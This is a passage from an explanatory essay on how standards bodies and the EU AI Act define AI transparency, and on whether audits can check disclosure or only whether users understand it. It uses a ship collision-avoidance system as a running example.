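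To confirm that a system meets level 3 for users, an assessor needs evidence that it discloses its reasons, but not that users understand them. Suppose the collision-avoidance system has a "Why?" button to meet this level. The assessor runs a simulated encounter, waits for the system to change course and presses the button. The screen shows that the ship turned to avoid the vessel ahead. Winfield and colleagues write that the test at every level is whether the required property is "demonstrably present", so the system passes even if no navigator has read the answer. A strict assessor might fail an answer written in computer code, because the definition requires a meaningful form, but that would rest on the assessor's own judgement of what navigators can read.

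The researchers' worked example, an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation, follows the same pattern. The toy reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an online visual guide for parents and children. The manual warns that a child may become addicted to the toy or trust it too much, but nobody has to check whether parents understood the warning.

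A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a system compliant without more detail, and they want assessments to list the level for each group.

The people drafting the standard disagreed about how much disclosure is enough. Some thought a plain log might suffice, while others wanted an explanation that puts events in context. An explanation is easier to follow, but the system has to interpret events to produce it, which can introduce errors or bias. They also asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves.

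Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, show that researchers can check disclosure thoroughly without involving users. They adopted the draft's definition and designed software for a drone that retrieves objects. They then applied model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to a 44-state model. They proved, among other things, that a drone that has parked itself after an engine fault will always go on to adopt the task of sending its position to its human teammate. A simulator trial with a few dozen faults could not give the same assurance. But the proof does not cover whether the teammate will understand the message.

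The requirement that information be honest is also hard to enforce. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) examines a sample assessment of a medical diagnosis system in the standard's appendix. The assessment requires the system to answer "why?" and "what if?" questions, but not evidence that the answers give the real reasons. The paper's own scoresheet requires that evidence. One suggested check is to find two situations in which the system acts differently and see whether its explanation mentions only things present in both. If the ship turns in one encounter and holds its course in another, a fishing boat present in both cannot fully explain the turn.

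When the researchers asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit, it could answer many kinds of questions about its recommendations. They found no information on whether those answers reflected its actual reasons. ChatGPT would have scored well on a checklist that covered only the kinds of questions a system can answer.

### The ISO/IEC and DIN definitions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC come closer to defining transparency purely as a design feature. Their *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines it as "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". This information is supposed to help people understand the system better, so understanding is a benefit of transparency rather than part of it. The taxonomy sorts the information by whether it concerns the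 system's social and environmental context, the system itself, its models or its data. ISO and IEC expect the taxonomy to help auditors, among others.

An ISO/IEC technical report defines transparency still more narrowly. *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, quotes the definition as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". By that definition, publishing the collision-avoidance system's source code would make the system more transparent, but marking the oncoming ship in red would not.

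Germany's standards institute, DIN, adopted the ISO/IEC taxonomy as a German standard in July 2026 (catalogue entry for DIN, *Information technology*, 2026). A month later, it published a specification that gives users a larger role. *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency as providing appropriate information "in order to sufficiently understand the relevant parts of an AI system". According to the specification, the purpose of transparency is to let users and others make informed decisions about the system and its results. The provider's task is still to supply information, but the amount and kind depend on what people need to understand.

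The specification turns this into questions, including what information to provide, why, to whom, how and when. For the navigator's system, the manufacturer might answer that the information should go to qualified deck officers before they accept a turn. An auditor could check that the manufacturer had answered every question, but would need to test some officers to find out whether the answers were right.

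In its business plan for the project, DIN (2024) gave two reasons for the work: existing documents differed on which properties of a system to disclose and lacked uniform terminology. DIN called for results that others could trace objectively and reproducibly. Under the plan, any interested party could apply to join the group, which would decide by simple majority and publish no draft for public comment. The specification therefore represents agreement among its participants rather than across the whole industry.

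DIN's earlier *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the neighbouring term "explainability" entirely in terms of comprehension, as "the ability to understand how AI makes decisions" in the wording of DIN's summary. According to its scope, the document is a guide and not a specification of requirements, so it could define explainability as understanding without including a way for an assessor to measure it.

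### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The provider is the company that develops such a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses it. If the navigator's system counted as high-risk, its manufacturer would be the provider, the shipping company would be the deployer, and the navigator would be the person overseeing it.

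The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret" its output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known risks of using it.

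The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it "to properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations and "to correctly interpret" its output. They must also be able to disregard its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Some of this wording describes the product, and some describes what people can do with it. The table lists the evidence a provider would need if an assessor read each phrase literally.

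| Wording | Feature or outcome? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Designed and developed in such a way" (both articles) | Feature | Design records and a system to inspect |
| Required contents of the instructions (Article 13) | Feature | The instructions, with test results to support the figures |
| "Comprehensible to deployers" (Article 13) | Outcome | Answers from typical readers to questions about the instructions |
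| "Interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Article 13) | Outcome | Typical deployers' interpretations of real outputs, and their decisions |
| "Properly understand" and "correctly interpret" (Article 14) | Outcome | Overseers' answers to questions about the system and its output |
| A "stop" button or similar procedure (Article 14) | Feature | A demonstration that the system halts safely |

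Both articles use the word "enable" to link the features to the outcomes, so what they require depends on how that word is read. A manufacturer might argue that it enables the navigator to understand the system by giving her the necessary information, in which case a checklist would be enough. A regulator might insist that every overseer must understand the system, which would put the manufacturer in breach whenever a tired officer misread the screen. The word could also mean that suitable overseers must be able to understand the system under normal conditions, which the manufacturer could show by testing a sample of qualified officers.

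The third reading, which treats transparency as a disposition, fits the wording best. "Properly" and "correctly" would add little if handing over information were enough, and "enabled" would be a strange word if every overseer had to succeed. But neither article mentions a test of comprehension, so a provider could try to rely on expert reviews instead. In its summary of Article 13, the Commission writes that deployers should be able to "understand" outputs, where the article has "interpret", but the summary is not legally binding.

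The law also divides responsibility for understanding between providers and deployers. Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, which could include training. *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve articles on oversight and concluded that it requires more than transparency. In their account, designers build transparency into the interface, but oversight also depends on the overseer's expertise, alertness and power to intervene. They cite research on automated cars in which drivers often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control, a delay that inspecting the car's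 display alone would not reveal.

Providers have some time to work out what evidence they need. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. According to the institute's *Article 13*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the wording of Article 13 or 14.

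The European Commission has also adopted *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but these deal with Article 50, which covers duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and has applied since 2 August 2026. They do not settle what "enable" means in Articles 13 and 14.

### What an audit can catch

The main argument for writing disclosure into rules is that auditors can check it. Two auditors with the same list should reach the same result, and a manufacturer can correct an omission before the product goes on sale. Some omissions are serious. An inspector who compared the 737 MAX's flight manual with its software could have found that the manual left out MCAS. Disclosure also helps accident investigators, who have the time and training to study a log but cannot recover information that the system never recorded.

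The main argument against it is that documents can pass even if nobody understands them. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) discusses AI that governments use for decisions such as parking fines and benefits. It draws on David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where people can also understand and use it. An organisation can open all its files to people who can't make sense of them. It can even hide a fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it.

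A ship's manual could do the same by mentioning on page 640 that the radar often misses small wooden boats. The manual would be complete and correct, but the navigator would probably never read the warning. Article 13 gives some protection by requiring instructions to be concise and clear, but an auditor who checked only the list of contents would pass the manual.

Rules can require information to suit its audience without requiring a test of whether that audience understands it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls for explanations whose technical detail suits the "assumed level of qualification" of users. An auditor can check that the manufacturer stated the level it assumed and wrote for readers at that level. If the assumption is wrong, an explanation can pass the audit even though its users don't understand it.

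Asking about understanding doesn't guarantee it either. Winikoff and colleagues quote two questions from an assessment list associated with the EU's ethics guidelines, on whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users about their understanding. An organisation could truthfully answer yes to both even if every survey showed that users were confused. A survey may also record only how well users think they understand. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and such people might give reassuring answers.

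A rule that required users to actually understand the system would have to specify who is tested, under what conditions, and what counts as a pass. Liu's functional transparency score could provide a threshold. Regulators would also need to decide when a software update requires a new test, and stop manufacturers from choosing or coaching the participants.

Such a test could help show who is at fault when a crew misunderstands the system. If most qualified officers fail it, the manufacturer probably needs to improve the display or the instructions. If they pass and one ship's crew still cannot interpret the advice, the shipping company should look at its training and whom it puts on watch.
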